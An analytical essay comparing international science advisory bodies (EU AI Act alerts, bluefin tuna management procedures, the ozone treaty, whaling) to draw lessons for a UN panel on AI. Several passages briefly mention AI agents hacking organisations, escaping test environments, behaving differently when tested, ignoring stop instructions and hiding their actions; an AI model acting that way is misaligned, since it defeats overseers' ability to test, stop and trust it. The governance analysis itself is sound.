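Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the EU's scientific panel on AI can go beyond reporting to governments in general and send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a particular general-purpose model. The panel must have reason to suspect that the model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with "systemic risk", a classification that brings extra legal duties. The alert must describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company that provides the model.

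Only the scientific panel can issue an alert under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, although companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate right to complain. After an alert, the Commission can investigate once it has informed the board of national representatives that helps to apply the Act. It can also require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. But Article 90 doesn't require the Commission to act, gives it no deadline and doesn't make it tell the public why it has declined. The Commission therefore has to explain less than a British minister who rejects the climate committee's recommended carbon budget, though it has much stronger powers to act on advice it accepts.

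The panel doesn't seem to have issued an alert by early December 2026. That is weak evidence, since Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish alerts and the panel had existed for only six months. Its special meeting in October on AI agents that hacked other organisations was an obvious occasion for one, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Commission about their incidents, so an alert would have added little. Alerts are most useful when a regulator hasn't noticed a danger or is reluctant to investigate it.

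As soon as an alert is issued, it is also clear which company stands to lose. That company will dispute the evidence, its home government may complain, and the Commission has to decide under that pressure. Some fisheries have reduced this kind of conflict by agreeing on the response before anyone knows whom it will hurt.

### Management procedures and southern bluefin tuna

Under a management procedure, governments agree in advance on a formula that turns stock data into a catch limit. Scientists choose between possible formulas by simulation:

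1. They build many computer versions of the fishery. Each fits the past data but assumes something different about what nobody knows, such as how many young fish survive.
2. They generate a year of survey results for one version, with realistic errors.
3. They apply a candidate formula to those results to get a catch limit, and subtract the catch from the simulated stock.
4. They repeat this for several decades, in every version of the fishery, and then do the same with the other formulas.

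Governments then compare the formulas on measures such as how much fish boats caught, how often the stock collapsed and how sharply the catch limit changed from one period to the next. They decide how much risk to accept, which is their job. The scientists don't have to agree on which version of the fishery is true. A good formula does reasonably well in nearly all the versions.

The southern bluefin commission adopted such a formula in 2011, after its scientists had argued for years about whether the stock would recover. The spawning stock was then about 5% of its size before fishing began. The governments chose a formula that gave the stock a 70% chance of reaching 20% of its pre-fishing size by 2035. The formula used the catch rates of longline boats and an aerial survey of young tuna off southern Australia. It set the catch limit for three years at a time, with no change larger than 3,000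 tonnes. The limit rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 17,647 in 2018, and scientists estimated in 2020 that the stock had reached 20%, 15 years early. In 2019 the commission agreed on a new formula with a target of 30%.

This is an impressive record, but the governments had already made the painful decision in 2009, when they cut the limit by 20%. Since 2011 the formula has only raised the limit or left it unchanged. Nobody knows whether Japan or Australia would accept a result that cut its fleet's catch by a third.

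Limits on change make a formula easier to accept, but they delay cuts in the catch. Suppose boats may catch 10,000 tonnes a year, a survey shows that the stock has halved, and the formula gives 5,000. If the rule allows a cut of at most 30% every three years, the limit falls only to 7,000. Over those three years, boats will take 6,000 tonnes more than the formula alone would have allowed. The simulations include such delays, so governments can see the extra risk before they agree to it.

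The cap also limits increases. ICES's advised catch for blue whiting in 2027 is up 25% to 1,064,191 tonnes, the largest yearly rise the stock's long-term plan allows, according to Local.fo. But that plan covers only the total catch, while the southern bluefin commission's members have also agreed on how to divide theirs.

Both tuna commissions have a procedure for exceptional circumstances. Every year, scientists check whether the new data still fall within the range they simulated. If not, they can advise governments to depart from the formula. Without this step, governments might keep following the formula in conditions nobody had tested it for.

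### How Atlantic bluefin tuna recovered

Atlantic bluefin tuna is the best case for comparing how governments respond to the same kind of scientific advice under different pressure. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets the catch limits, and a committee of scientists from its member countries advises it. The table shows limits for the larger, eastern stock, which spawns in the Mediterranean.

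| Decision | Years covered | Scientists' advice (tonnes a year) | Limit adopted (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | About 15,000 | 29,500 |
| 2008 | 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 |
| 2009 | 2010 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 13,500 |
| 2010 | 2011 | No more than 13,500 | 12,900 |
| 2017 | 2018 to 2020 | No more than 36,000 | 28,200, rising to 36,000 |
| 2022 | 2023 to 2025 | 40,570, from the agreed formula | 40,570 |

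The catch limits before 2009 were about twice what the scientists advised, and boats exceeded even those. The scientists estimated the 2007 catch at about 61,000 tonnes, more than double the legal amount. Purse seiners, ships that surround whole shoals with a net, were selling live tuna to fattening farms, where nobody could easily weigh or count them. In 2008 independent reviewers appointed by ICCAT wrote that many people regarded its management of the fishery as an international disgrace.

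In 2009 Monaco proposed listing Atlantic bluefin tuna under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. The listing would have banned international commercial trade in the fish, and because Japan bought most of the catch, it would have closed the fishery's main market. That November, four months before the CITES vote, ICCAT, the commission that manages the fishery, cut the 2010 catch limit to 13,500 tonnes, from the 19,950 it had planned a year earlier. Its members also agreed to suspend the fishery in 2011 if the commission's scientists found a serious threat of collapse.

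CITES members rejected the ban in March 2010, by 68 votes to 20 with 30 abstentions. ICCAT still lowered the limit again that November. Fear of the vote can't be the whole explanation, then, though the ban's supporters could have tried again. ICCAT had also begun to enforce its rules. It shortened the purse seiners' season to a month, put observers on the boats and at the farms, and required documents tracking each fish from the net to the buyer.

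The scientists had always given ICCAT a specific number, and ICCAT had always had to set one. The advice barely changed between 2006 and 2009. The link that Sundqvist and Linke describe was therefore in place both when governments ignored the science and when they followed it. The consequences of ignoring the science changed, and so did the chance of getting caught.

Luck helped too, because an unusually large number of fish hatched in 2003 survived. By 2017 the scientists thought the stock could support catches of 36,000 tonnes a year, and in 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern".

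In 2022 ICCAT replaced its yearly arguments with a management procedure for both the eastern stock and the smaller western one, which mix in the open ocean. Scientists had tested candidate procedures on 48 simulated versions of the fishery. Governments wanted at least a 60% chance of a healthy stock that boats weren't overfishing, and no more than a 15% chance of the stock falling below a danger level. Scientists had long disagreed about whether the western stock could again produce as many young as it had in the early 1970s. If it could, it was badly depleted, and if not, it had nearly recovered. They no longer had to settle the question, because the procedure worked acceptably either way.

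The new formula raised the eastern limit by 13% and, when applied again in 2025, raised it to about 48,400 tonnes. Like the southern bluefin rule, it started when the stock was growing, and it has not yet required large cuts in the east.

### Lost certificates and worried supermarkets

Buyers can also put pressure on governments. The Marine Stewardship Council, whose blue label identifies sustainable seafood to shoppers, suspended its certificates for north-east Atlantic mackerel in 2019 and for herring and blue whiting at the end of 2020. The countries had no agreement that kept catches within ICES's advice. According to Fishnews, the Council estimates that over the past decade boats have caught about 7.5 million tonnes more of the three stocks than scientists advised.

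Years without the label haven't produced an agreement on shares. Sturgeon reported that in October 2026 European supermarkets were still warning the industry that mackerel and herring needed a long-term solution. The label is a weak incentive for any single government because it depends on the total catch. If Norway cut its quota and the others didn't, Norwegian mackerel still wouldn't qualify. Many buyers in Asia and Africa also don't ask for the label. The threat to close the main bluefin market was stronger because it would have affected every fleet at once, from a known date.

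Both kinds of pressure relied on scientists' numbers. The Council can compare the total catch with ICES's figure and suspend a certificate, but the UN AI Panel provides no such figure for a hospital or bank that buys AI.

### Where scientists' limits bind

American fishery law makes some scientific advice binding. Eight regional councils, made up largely of state officials and people from the fishing industry, manage the fish in federal waters. Since Congress amended the law in 2006, their catch limits "may not exceed the fishing level recommendations" of their scientific committees. The councils can still set lower limits, divide the catch and decide how much risk of overfishing to accept, but they can't exceed the scientific advice the way the four governments did with mackerel.

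The rule has forced cuts. In 2013 the New England council reduced the limit for Gulf of Maine cod by 77%, despite fierce objections from the fleet. In 2023, 94% of US stocks with a known status weren't subject to overfishing. But the cod still hasn't recovered, which shows that a binding limit is no better than the estimate behind it. Binding advice also shifts political disputes to the science, because boat owners who can't persuade the council have every reason to attack the stock assessment.

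Congress could do this because it has authority over the councils. No body has such authority over the countries that develop AI.

### What a pre-agreed rule for AI would need

Governments could still bind themselves in advance, as ICCAT's members did. They would need a threshold, a measurement that all sides trust, and a response stated beforehand. The EU already has a simple rule of this type. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

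| Part of the rule | Southern bluefin tuna | EU rule for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A target size for the spawning stock | 10^25 operations in training |
| Measurement | Catch rates and scientific surveys | Mainly the developer's own count |
| Response | A new catch limit from the formula | Extra duties to test the model and reduce risks |

The EU's threshold is easy to check, and a company knows before training whether it will cross it. But it measures the computing used in training, not how dangerous the model is. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed number gradually misses more of the models it is meant to catch. The Commission can change the threshold, but doing so reopens the argument that a pre-agreed rule is supposed to settle.

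A rule based on what models can do would track the danger more closely. For example, governments could agree that an independent laboratory would test each new model on the same hidden set of tasks that involve escaping from a test environment. If a model succeeded at more than one in ten of them, its developer would have to keep it off the internet until outside reviewers had approved its safeguards. The one-in-ten threshold is invented, and choosing a real one would be a political decision about risk, like the 50% in ICES's mackerel advice.

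Measurement would be the hardest part. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compares present AI policy to regulating road safety "without agreed speed limits, crash tests", or even a shared definition of a car. She wants to connect the Panel with the network of government institutes that test AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the Panel help develop a common testing framework for the most capable models. According to a session co-chair in a United Nations transcript, Guterres called in Geneva for common baselines for such systems and common ways to verify them. These are still proposals. Even with common tests, a model that recognises it is being tested could pass without being safe.

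Nobody could test an AI rule as thoroughly as a tuna fishing rule. Fisheries scientists can simulate a stock because they know roughly how fish grow, breed and die, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate the chance of a disaster from an AI model's test score. Governments could still apply a proposed rule to older AI models and check when it would have required action. If it would not have required action before the hacking incidents of 2026, or would have required it for dozens of harmless chatbots, they could change the rule before adopting it.

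Some features of the tuna rules would suit AI badly. A tuna catch limit lasts three years. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow 35-fold to 500-fold in that time. An AI rule would need new measurements every few months and a quick procedure for exceptional circumstances. Caps on how much a limit can change, which protect fleets from sudden cuts, would be dangerous for AI if they slowed the response to a sudden jump in ability.

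It would also be harder to agree on a rule before knowing who will lose, because American and Chinese companies would almost certainly reach any high threshold first, and both governments know it. Agreement is most likely on a threshold that no model has yet reached, because no company would have to withdraw a product when the rule took effect. It would also help to apply the response to every developer that crossed the threshold, so that neither country had to restrain its companies alone.

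A rule like this could give the UN AI Panel influence without changing its mandate. Governments would choose a threshold and a response in advance, outside laboratories would have to run the tests, and the Panel could then report that a model had crossed the threshold. The Panel would be making only a scientific finding, because governments would already have written the policy themselves.

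## Why some panels are heeded and others are not

The governments that fish Atlantic bluefin tuna first ignored scientific advice and later followed it, but one fishery can't show which causes matter elsewhere. To find causes that apply more widely, political scientists have compared whole treaty systems, each consisting of an agreement and its meetings, rules and scientific committee. Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) compared six such systems in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* and concluded that the design of a scientific committee matters but is "seldom decisive".

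### Six treaty systems compared

Andresen and colleagues asked how far governments followed the scientists' advice in each system, and how much the system did to solve its problem. Their article is a commentary with no new data. It relies on earlier case studies, many by Steinar Andresen and other researchers in Norway, and on judgements about what would have happened without the scientists.

One explanation for why governments heed some panels more than others is the type of problem. A problem is benign if governments want much the same outcome and scientists understand it well. It is malign if governments' interests or values clash strongly, and unsettled science makes it worse. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022) describes a spectrum from identical preferences to increasingly sharp conflict.

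| Problem | Conflict | Science | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Low | Settled early | Followed the advice |
| Acid rain in Europe | Moderate | Disputed, then settled | Followed it more closely over time |
| North Sea pollution | Moderate | Disputed, then settled | Followed it more closely over time |
| Climate change | High | Settled on the main points | Accepted the findings, but emissions rose |
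| Loss of biodiversity | High | Settled on how serious it is | Accepted the findings, but losses continued |
| Whaling | High | Disputed for decades | Set the advice aside |

Scientists broadly agreed about ozone, climate and biodiversity, yet governments acted on the advice only for ozone. In these three cases, the degree of conflict explains the difference rather than the state of the science, since replacing a few chemicals was much easier than changing how countries produce energy or use land.

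Agreement among scientists made more difference in the two regional systems. Britain at first resisted action on both acid rain and the North Sea by saying that the evidence was inconclusive, but that argument became harder to make as the evidence grew. These systems also had fewer and more similar members, so the growing agreement among scientists may not be the whole explanation.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

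In 1974 scientists in the United States warned that CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments started negotiating in 1981 and signed a general treaty in 1985. That year British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC use in rich countries, and they later strengthened this to an almost complete ban.

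The dates don't quite fit the most obvious explanation, that the science was clear. Scientists firmly linked the thinning of the ozone layer to man-made chemicals only in 1988, the year after the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's three expert panels, on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, published their first reports in 1989. Governments agreed to the first cuts while the science was still uncertain, although they already knew about the Antarctic ozone hole and had a large international assessment from 1986.

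Science explains the later, deeper cuts better than the earlier ones. Within days of the 1988 finding, DuPont, the biggest producer, said it would stop making CFCs. Andresen and colleagues also credit the panels with much of the later tightening of the rules.

Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and those companies could sell substitutes. Andresen and colleagues think the substitutes were perhaps the most important cause. But many substitutes weren't yet on the market in 1987, and companies finished developing them after governments had agreed on a schedule of cuts. The treaty therefore helped create one of the conditions for its own success.

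The Montreal Protocol also had the support of the strongest country, the United States, which had led the research and pushed for strict rules. Kalfagianni and Young add that in 1990 Congress wrote the American commitments into the Clean Air Act with large majorities from both parties. This protected the commitments from changes of president, a protection that American promises on climate have lacked. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and received money from a Multilateral Fund.

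Some economists have argued that countries would have cut CFCs even without the Montreal Protocol. This is more plausible for rich countries, which had begun to restrict some uses before 1987, than for China and India, which joined the treaty only after governments had agreed to create a fund to help developing countries comply.

All these causes worked in the same direction at about the same time, so the ozone case can't show which mattered most. It does show that a problem can become more benign, because the fund changed what poorer countries stood to lose and the schedule of cuts did the same for companies. Researchers who now call the ozone problem benign are partly describing the treaty's effects, so "seldom decisive" looks a little too pessimistic about how much design matters.

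### Whaling: advice that neither side followed

The International Whaling Commission should have been a good setting for scientific advice. Its 1946 treaty states that changes to catch rules "shall be based on scientific findings" (Donovan and Hammond, *Scientific Committee Handbook*). On paper, that is a stronger link between science and decisions than any the UN AI Panel has with governments.

At first the whaling countries ran the commission. In *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*, Andresen (1993) describes how three scientists proposed the first Antarctic limit of 16,000 "blue whale units", with one blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales. One of the three recalled that 16,000 looked more reliable than 15,000 or 20,000. During the 1950s most of the commission's scientists came to think the limit was too high, but they couldn't say by how much, and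 the commission kept it high.

In 1961 the commission brought in three scientists from countries that didn't hunt in the Antarctic, and they gave it specific figures. The commission lowered its limits, but whale numbers also fell, and by the mid-1960s the fleets couldn't find enough whales to fill even the reduced quotas. Andresen thinks the better advice probably helped, but that this scarcity mattered at least as much. In 1967 the commission finally set a limit below the scientists' estimate of what the whales could sustain.

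The majority then changed. Campaigners had made the whale a symbol of the environmental movement, and many countries with no whaling industry joined the commission. In 1982 it voted by 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Its scientists from non-whaling countries mostly argued that uncertainty justified caution, while those from whaling countries saw no reason to protect plentiful stocks. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization told the commission that there seemed to be "no scientific justification for a global moratorium". Andresen concludes that the motive was mainly political, though he warns that he may be biased because he is Norwegian.

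Later events are clearer evidence that the majority didn't want the advice. The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a formula for safe catch limits, a forerunner of the management procedures that tuna commissions later adopted. The commission accepted the formula but decided not to use it until members had agreed on an inspection system. The scientific committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993. The talks on inspection had reached an impasse by 2006, according to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

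Whichever side had the votes therefore used uncertainty to justify its position, first to keep hunting and then to stop. The second majority's decision wasn't necessarily worse for going beyond the advice, since many whale populations have grown under the ban. But people who think killing whales is wrong have little use for even a good estimate of how many they could safely kill.

### What the larger comparisons found

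Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Andresen and colleagues, arguing that the design of a treaty system often matters more than whether its problem is benign or malign. His examples are Atlantic tuna, which generally friendly countries managed badly, and Antarctica, where the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War.

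The tuna example has become stronger since Young wrote. The stock recovered under largely the same governments once the commission enforced its rules, although the threat of a trade ban also helped. Antarctica is weaker evidence, because neither superpower had to give up a profitable industry there. Young is writing about whole treaty systems, including their funding and enforcement, whereas Andresen and colleagues' phrase refers only to the scientific committee, so both could be right.

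Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, compared two databases. The smaller divides 14 treaty systems into 37 usable cases, and the larger contains 172 sets of expert ratings for parts of 23 systems. The table shows how closely two features of a problem were linked to success, after allowing for other factors one at a time. Zero means no link, and a figure closer to −1 means success was rarer where the feature was stronger.

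| Measure of success | Unsettled science | Political conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller database: governments and companies changed their behaviour | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Smaller database: the system helped to solve the problem | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| Larger database: members complied with the rules | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Larger database: the system helped to improve the problem | −0.20 | −0.31 |

In the smaller database, conflict did little damage on its own but was "lethal" when combined with unsettled science. Good knowledge seemed to reduce the harm done by conflict, which gives scientific panels a larger role than the six cases suggest. The larger database showed a weaker effect on whether the problem improved and no effect on compliance.

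The odds of a substantial change in behaviour were 19 to 1 (95%) when a strong treaty system dealt with a benign, well-understood problem, and 1 to 8 (about 11%) when a weak system dealt with a malign, poorly understood one. These are the extreme cases, and they differ in three ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show how much a stronger system alone would achieve.

In the larger database, members complied only slightly better with legally binding rules than with other rules, and binding rules were associated with less improvement in the problem. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that governments may be reluctant to bind themselves to demanding rules, though their data only weakly support this.

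### How far to trust this evidence

Six cases are a small sample when more than 32 international science advisory panels operate in environmental policy (Haas, 2018, *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics*). The larger databases mostly divide a few treaty systems into parts, and the parts of one system aren't independent of one another. Andresen also worked on the smaller database, so its results and the 2018 article are not separate confirmations.

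Governments may create a strong panel because they already intend to act, as they did for ozone, and the panel then gets credit for an earlier decision. Experts also rated both the problems and the results, often knowing how a case had ended, so they could easily have judged a problem benign because governments had solved it.

The hardest step is estimating what would have happened without the treaty. Young gives a formula for effectiveness:

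E = (actual result − result without the treaty) / (best possible result − result without the treaty)

Suppose that countries in a treaty cut a pollutant by 40%, and the best possible cut was 80%. If they would have cut it by 10% without the treaty, the treaty's score is (40 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 0.43. If they would have cut it by 35% anyway, the score is only 0.11. The same treaty can therefore be rated a moderate success or a near failure depending on the cut countries would have made without it, which nobody can observe.

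There is even less evidence about how to design the committees themselves. Behdinan, Gunn and colleagues screened 1,895 reviews for *An Overview of Systematic Reviews to Inform the Institutional Design* (2018) and found six that met their criteria, all of low or moderate quality. The six mainly covered medical guidelines, diagnosis, patient involvement and small groups. From these reviews, they recommend committees of six to twelve people. The UN AI Panel has 40 members, but its working groups are about the recommended size.

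### Whether science and politics can be separated

In these comparisons, experts first produce science and governments then accept or reject it. Many scholars who study science and society think this "linear model" is wrong. Sundqvist and Linke describe two alternatives. Under "co-production", which Sheila Jasanoff developed, political aims influence which facts researchers look for, and those facts influence what governments think they can do. Under "multiple worlds", science and politics remain separate and work differently. Politicians need a problem they can act on before the next election, which a more thorough report doesn't provide.

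Jasanoff's *Cosmopolitan Knowledge* uses climate change as evidence against the linear model. Analysts had long assumed that scientific agreement would make political action easier, so climate should have been an easy case, but it was not. Silke Beck, who also criticizes the model, argues that putting science first makes matters worse, because governments that dislike a policy then attack the science instead of debating the policy.

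A panel that followed this view would involve officials and affected groups in choosing its questions and help particular governments compare courses of action. It would also state its value judgements openly. For example, when the UN AI Panel warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, it implied some standard for how much protection is enough. A co-produced report might set out several standards and show which safeguards would meet each.

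Andresen and colleagues agree that strict objectivity is probably out of reach, but they would still leave the assessment to scientists and let other groups lobby afterwards. They think adding participants to a body as large as the IPCC would make it unmanageable. The whaling commission's history partly supports their view. Its most useful advice in the early 1960s came from outsiders, and its scientific committee was deeply divided in the 1980s, when science and politics had become hard to tell apart. But the commission's members also disagreed by then about whether its purpose was to manage whaling or end it, and separating science from politics would not have settled that.

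Keeping science separate from politics seems to work best when governments share an aim and need to know how to achieve it. When they disagree about the aim, more facts mostly give each side more arguments for its own position. A panel can still help by showing them which of their disagreements are about facts.

### Where advanced AI falls on the scale

Advanced AI looks more like climate change than like ozone depletion. The United States and China control most of the computing power, and each would fear falling behind if it held back alone. The United States, the strongest power, led the campaign to protect the ozone layer but has opposed the UN AI Panel. Its opposition probably matters a great deal, although systems whose strongest members pushed for action did better in the smaller of the two databases and slightly worse in the larger.

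The science is also unsettled, as the evidence gaps that the Panel listed in July show. AI therefore combines rivalry with scientific uncertainty, the two features that do the most damage together according to the smaller database. A panel can do more about the uncertainty than about the rivalry, but the climate record shows that greater certainty may not be enough, and the ozone negotiators acted before they had it.

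A handful of companies build the most capable models, so an agreement on them would need to cover far fewer firms than one on greenhouse gases. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. DuPont could also sell its customers another coolant, whereas a company that holds back a more capable model has no obvious substitute to offer. Safeguards that barely reduce performance would come closest.

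Some arguments about AI also resemble the one about whaling. A panel's estimate of the danger won't change the mind of someone who thinks that nobody should build machines more capable than humans, or of someone who thinks that governments should not limit research.

Some AI problems are more benign than others, though. No government wants an AI agent to break out of a test and attack its hospitals, so governments might well use a panel's findings on how to contain agents. They are much less likely to accept findings that imply slowing AI development, because their interests conflict on that question. Even containment has a malign side, since a developer that takes more precautions may fall behind one that takes fewer.

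If AI as a whole is a malign problem, the UN AI Panel's design conflicts with the advice of Andresen and colleagues. They think that panels on highly contested global problems need some political control at the final stage, partly because many developing countries see independent science as science by and for rich countries. The Panel has no such stage. But the evidence for this advice comes mainly from climate change, where governments approve the summaries and the treaty system is still one of the least effective of the six. The case for government approval therefore depends on the judgement that the results would have been even worse without it.

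## Designs proposed for an international panel on advanced AI

Researchers had published several designs for an AI panel before the UN General Assembly created one in August 2025. The designs differed most on how much control governments should have over the text of the panel's reports. Researchers and governments have also proposed bodies that would do more than report, such as one that could check AI models or call governments together when a model became dangerous.

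### The first calls for an IPCC for AI

In December 2018 Canada and France announced plans for an AI panel similar to the IPCC. It started work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum for governments and experts, which the OECD later absorbed. The idea returned after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC.

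*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, which would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of the most capable systems and on how to manage them. Its precedents were the IPCC, the biodiversity platform IPBES and the ozone treaty's science panel.

The commission was one of four institutions in the proposal. Another would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and the last would bring researchers together to work on safety. Ho and colleagues expected expert consensus to help spread AI's benefits and make its development safer, but not to harmonise regulation or reduce the risks from rivalry between states. The climate record supports this forecast, since governments accepted the IPCC's findings but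 kept arguing about who should cut emissions.

They also named two obstacles, politics and a shortage of research. The shortage was the more serious one in 2023. For its first report in 1990, the IPCC could use decades of temperature records and a well-established theory of how greenhouse gases trap heat. A commission on advanced AI would have summarised a small, new literature, much of it by company researchers. Five of the paper's 11 authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. This shows how few people outside such companies had the expertise, though it doesn't discredit the proposal, which includes monitoring them.

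Yoshua Bengio was another of the 11. He later chaired the International AI Safety Report, which took on much of the commission's work, with governments commenting rather than serving as members.

### Two reports instead of one

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argued that no single body could do the whole job because its aims would conflict. Governments are more likely to accept a report if many of them take part, but wide participation slows the work. Covering AI's benefits attracts the countries most worried about missing out on them, but adds more to argue about. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the newest company data.

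Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad one over a cycle of several years, with scientists and governments writing the text together much as they do at the IPCC. A separate group of independent academics would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse its list of questions but wouldn't control the answers. Pouget and colleagues thought this would free the experts to discuss forecasts and scenarios, which governments would probably dispute.

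The expert report needed a permanent host, and the paper rated three candidates: the network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models), the OECD, and the International Science Council (a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations).

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Ability to withstand disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
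| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

Pouget and colleagues called these ratings initial indications. China's absence from both the network and the OECD was a problem for two of the candidates.

Their plan for company data was more original. A trusted intermediary, perhaps a safety institute, would collect confidential results, then filter, combine and anonymise them. Suppose five companies each measure how often their agents ignore an instruction to stop, and get rates between 0.2% and 3%. The intermediary could publish the range without naming the companies. The companies would risk less by taking part, and the panel would learn something none of them had published. But readers couldn't tell which company had the 3% rate, and the panel couldn't check whether the five had run comparable tests.

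The UN could formally request the expert report each year and use it in its own report, and the two groups could share advisers. Pouget and colleagues warned against closer ties because a dispute in the UN might then delay the experts.

Governments did end up with two reports, but neither works like the UN half of this plan. The UN AI Panel reports every year, and governments have no say over its text. It is closer to the UN's scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, a model that Pouget and colleagues considered but thought less suitable for AI. Governments supply that committee with data and comment on its drafts but don't approve them, and it reports directly to the General Assembly. According to Pouget and colleagues, this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee doesn't address the economic benefits of nuclear technology, and only 31 countries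 sit on it. The UN AI Panel covers a field that changes monthly, has to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and reports to 193 countries.

The first of these differences is also an argument against government approval, which would slow the reports down. Approval doesn't guarantee political support either, since the United States had a say over every line of the IPCC's summaries and still left.

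The biggest weakness of having two reports is that governments can choose between them. A government that disliked a warning in the fast expert report could say that it was waiting for the official UN one. The proposal predicted that a good expert report would influence the UN process even without a formal link, as the British government's 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change had done. But the Stern Review didn't have to compete with a slower official report on the same question that some governments preferred.

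### A council that can outvote a minority

In May 2025, while diplomats were negotiating the UN AI Panel's terms, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise between the IPCC's system and complete independence. Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, also co-wrote the 2023 and 2024 proposals, so agreement among the three proposals isn't independent support for their shared ideas.

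Their panel had three layers:

- a council of 40 member states
- a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government
- four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each, on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and the UN's development goals

The Secretary-General would draw up a list of committee members from open nominations for the council to approve. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council. This would keep people with a direct stake off the committee while still allowing it to consult them.

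Each working group would publish a report every six months, first as a preliminary draft. The committee would use these reports to write the annual report, which would come out in time for the Global Dialogue. The council could then add footnotes with dissenting opinions, or change the wording if two-thirds of its members agreed. It would approve the final report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

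The six-monthly reports would have been a heavy burden. The four groups would have had to write eight reports a year between them, plus special reports on urgent topics. The UN AI Panel's unpaid members have to write only one report a year, plus their thematic briefs.

The two-thirds rule is a bigger problem, because it lets enough governments voting together rewrite a scientific finding. IPCC authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying report, but the proposal's summary gives the experts no such right. The rule's effect would also depend on how the UN divided the 40 seats. If seats were allocated in proportion to UN membership, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28, enough to pass any amendment without outside votes. The bloc is too diverse to vote together on everything, but its potential majority would still worry the US government.

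### One disputed sentence under three rules

Suppose a panel's experts write, "Developers cannot yet reliably stop an AI agent from hiding its actions," and 12 of 40 governments object, perhaps because companies in their countries sell such agents.

If the governments must agree by consensus, they have to either delete the sentence or soften it to something like "Developers face challenges in monitoring some AI agents", which is true of almost any technology. Either way, readers won't know that 28 governments accepted the original.

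Under the two-thirds rule, the 12 governments need 27 votes to change the sentence, so they have to persuade 15 others. If they can't, the sentence stays, with a footnote giving their objection.

If governments have no role in approving the text, as with the UN AI Panel, the sentence appears without a footnote. All 40 governments may ignore it, and the 12 that disagree with it don't have to explain their objections.

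The outcome changes with the number of governments that object.

| Governments objecting | Consensus | Two-thirds rule | No government approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted or softened | Stands, with a footnote | Stands |
| 12 | Deleted or softened | Stands, with a footnote | Stands |
| 14 | Deleted or softened | Stands, but the 14 can block the whole report | Stands |
| 27 | Deleted or softened | The 27 can rewrite it | Stands |

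The difference between 12 and 14 governments matters because the report as a whole also needs 27 votes. If 14 governments withhold their votes, the other 26 are one short. The 14 can then offer to approve the report in exchange for milder wording of the finding. The two-thirds rule therefore protects a finding well against a small group, but poorly against 14 governments willing to block the report.

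Every vote also counts the same, although governments have very different amounts of influence over AI. If the 12 included the United States and China, readers would learn more about what was likely to happen from the footnote than from the 28 governments' support.

A footnote requires a government to state its objection in public, where scientists can answer it, but readers could mistake that objection for a scientific one. The panel could reduce this risk by printing government footnotes separately from its own members' dissents.

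### Consensus led by a conference

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, proposed in 2025 that AI scientists organise the work themselves through NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. He distinguished three tasks: producing evidence, summarising it, and getting scientists to agree on what it means. He thought the International AI Safety Report summarised the evidence well, but that nobody was doing the third task for AI policy.

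He argued that scientists and policymakers would both trust NeurIPS to do it. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and the conference received more than 25,000 papers in 2025. It could start with cheap trials, such as a year-round working group and a category of papers analysing conflicting evidence. It could also hold public debates and survey researchers before and after the conference to find out how far they agreed.

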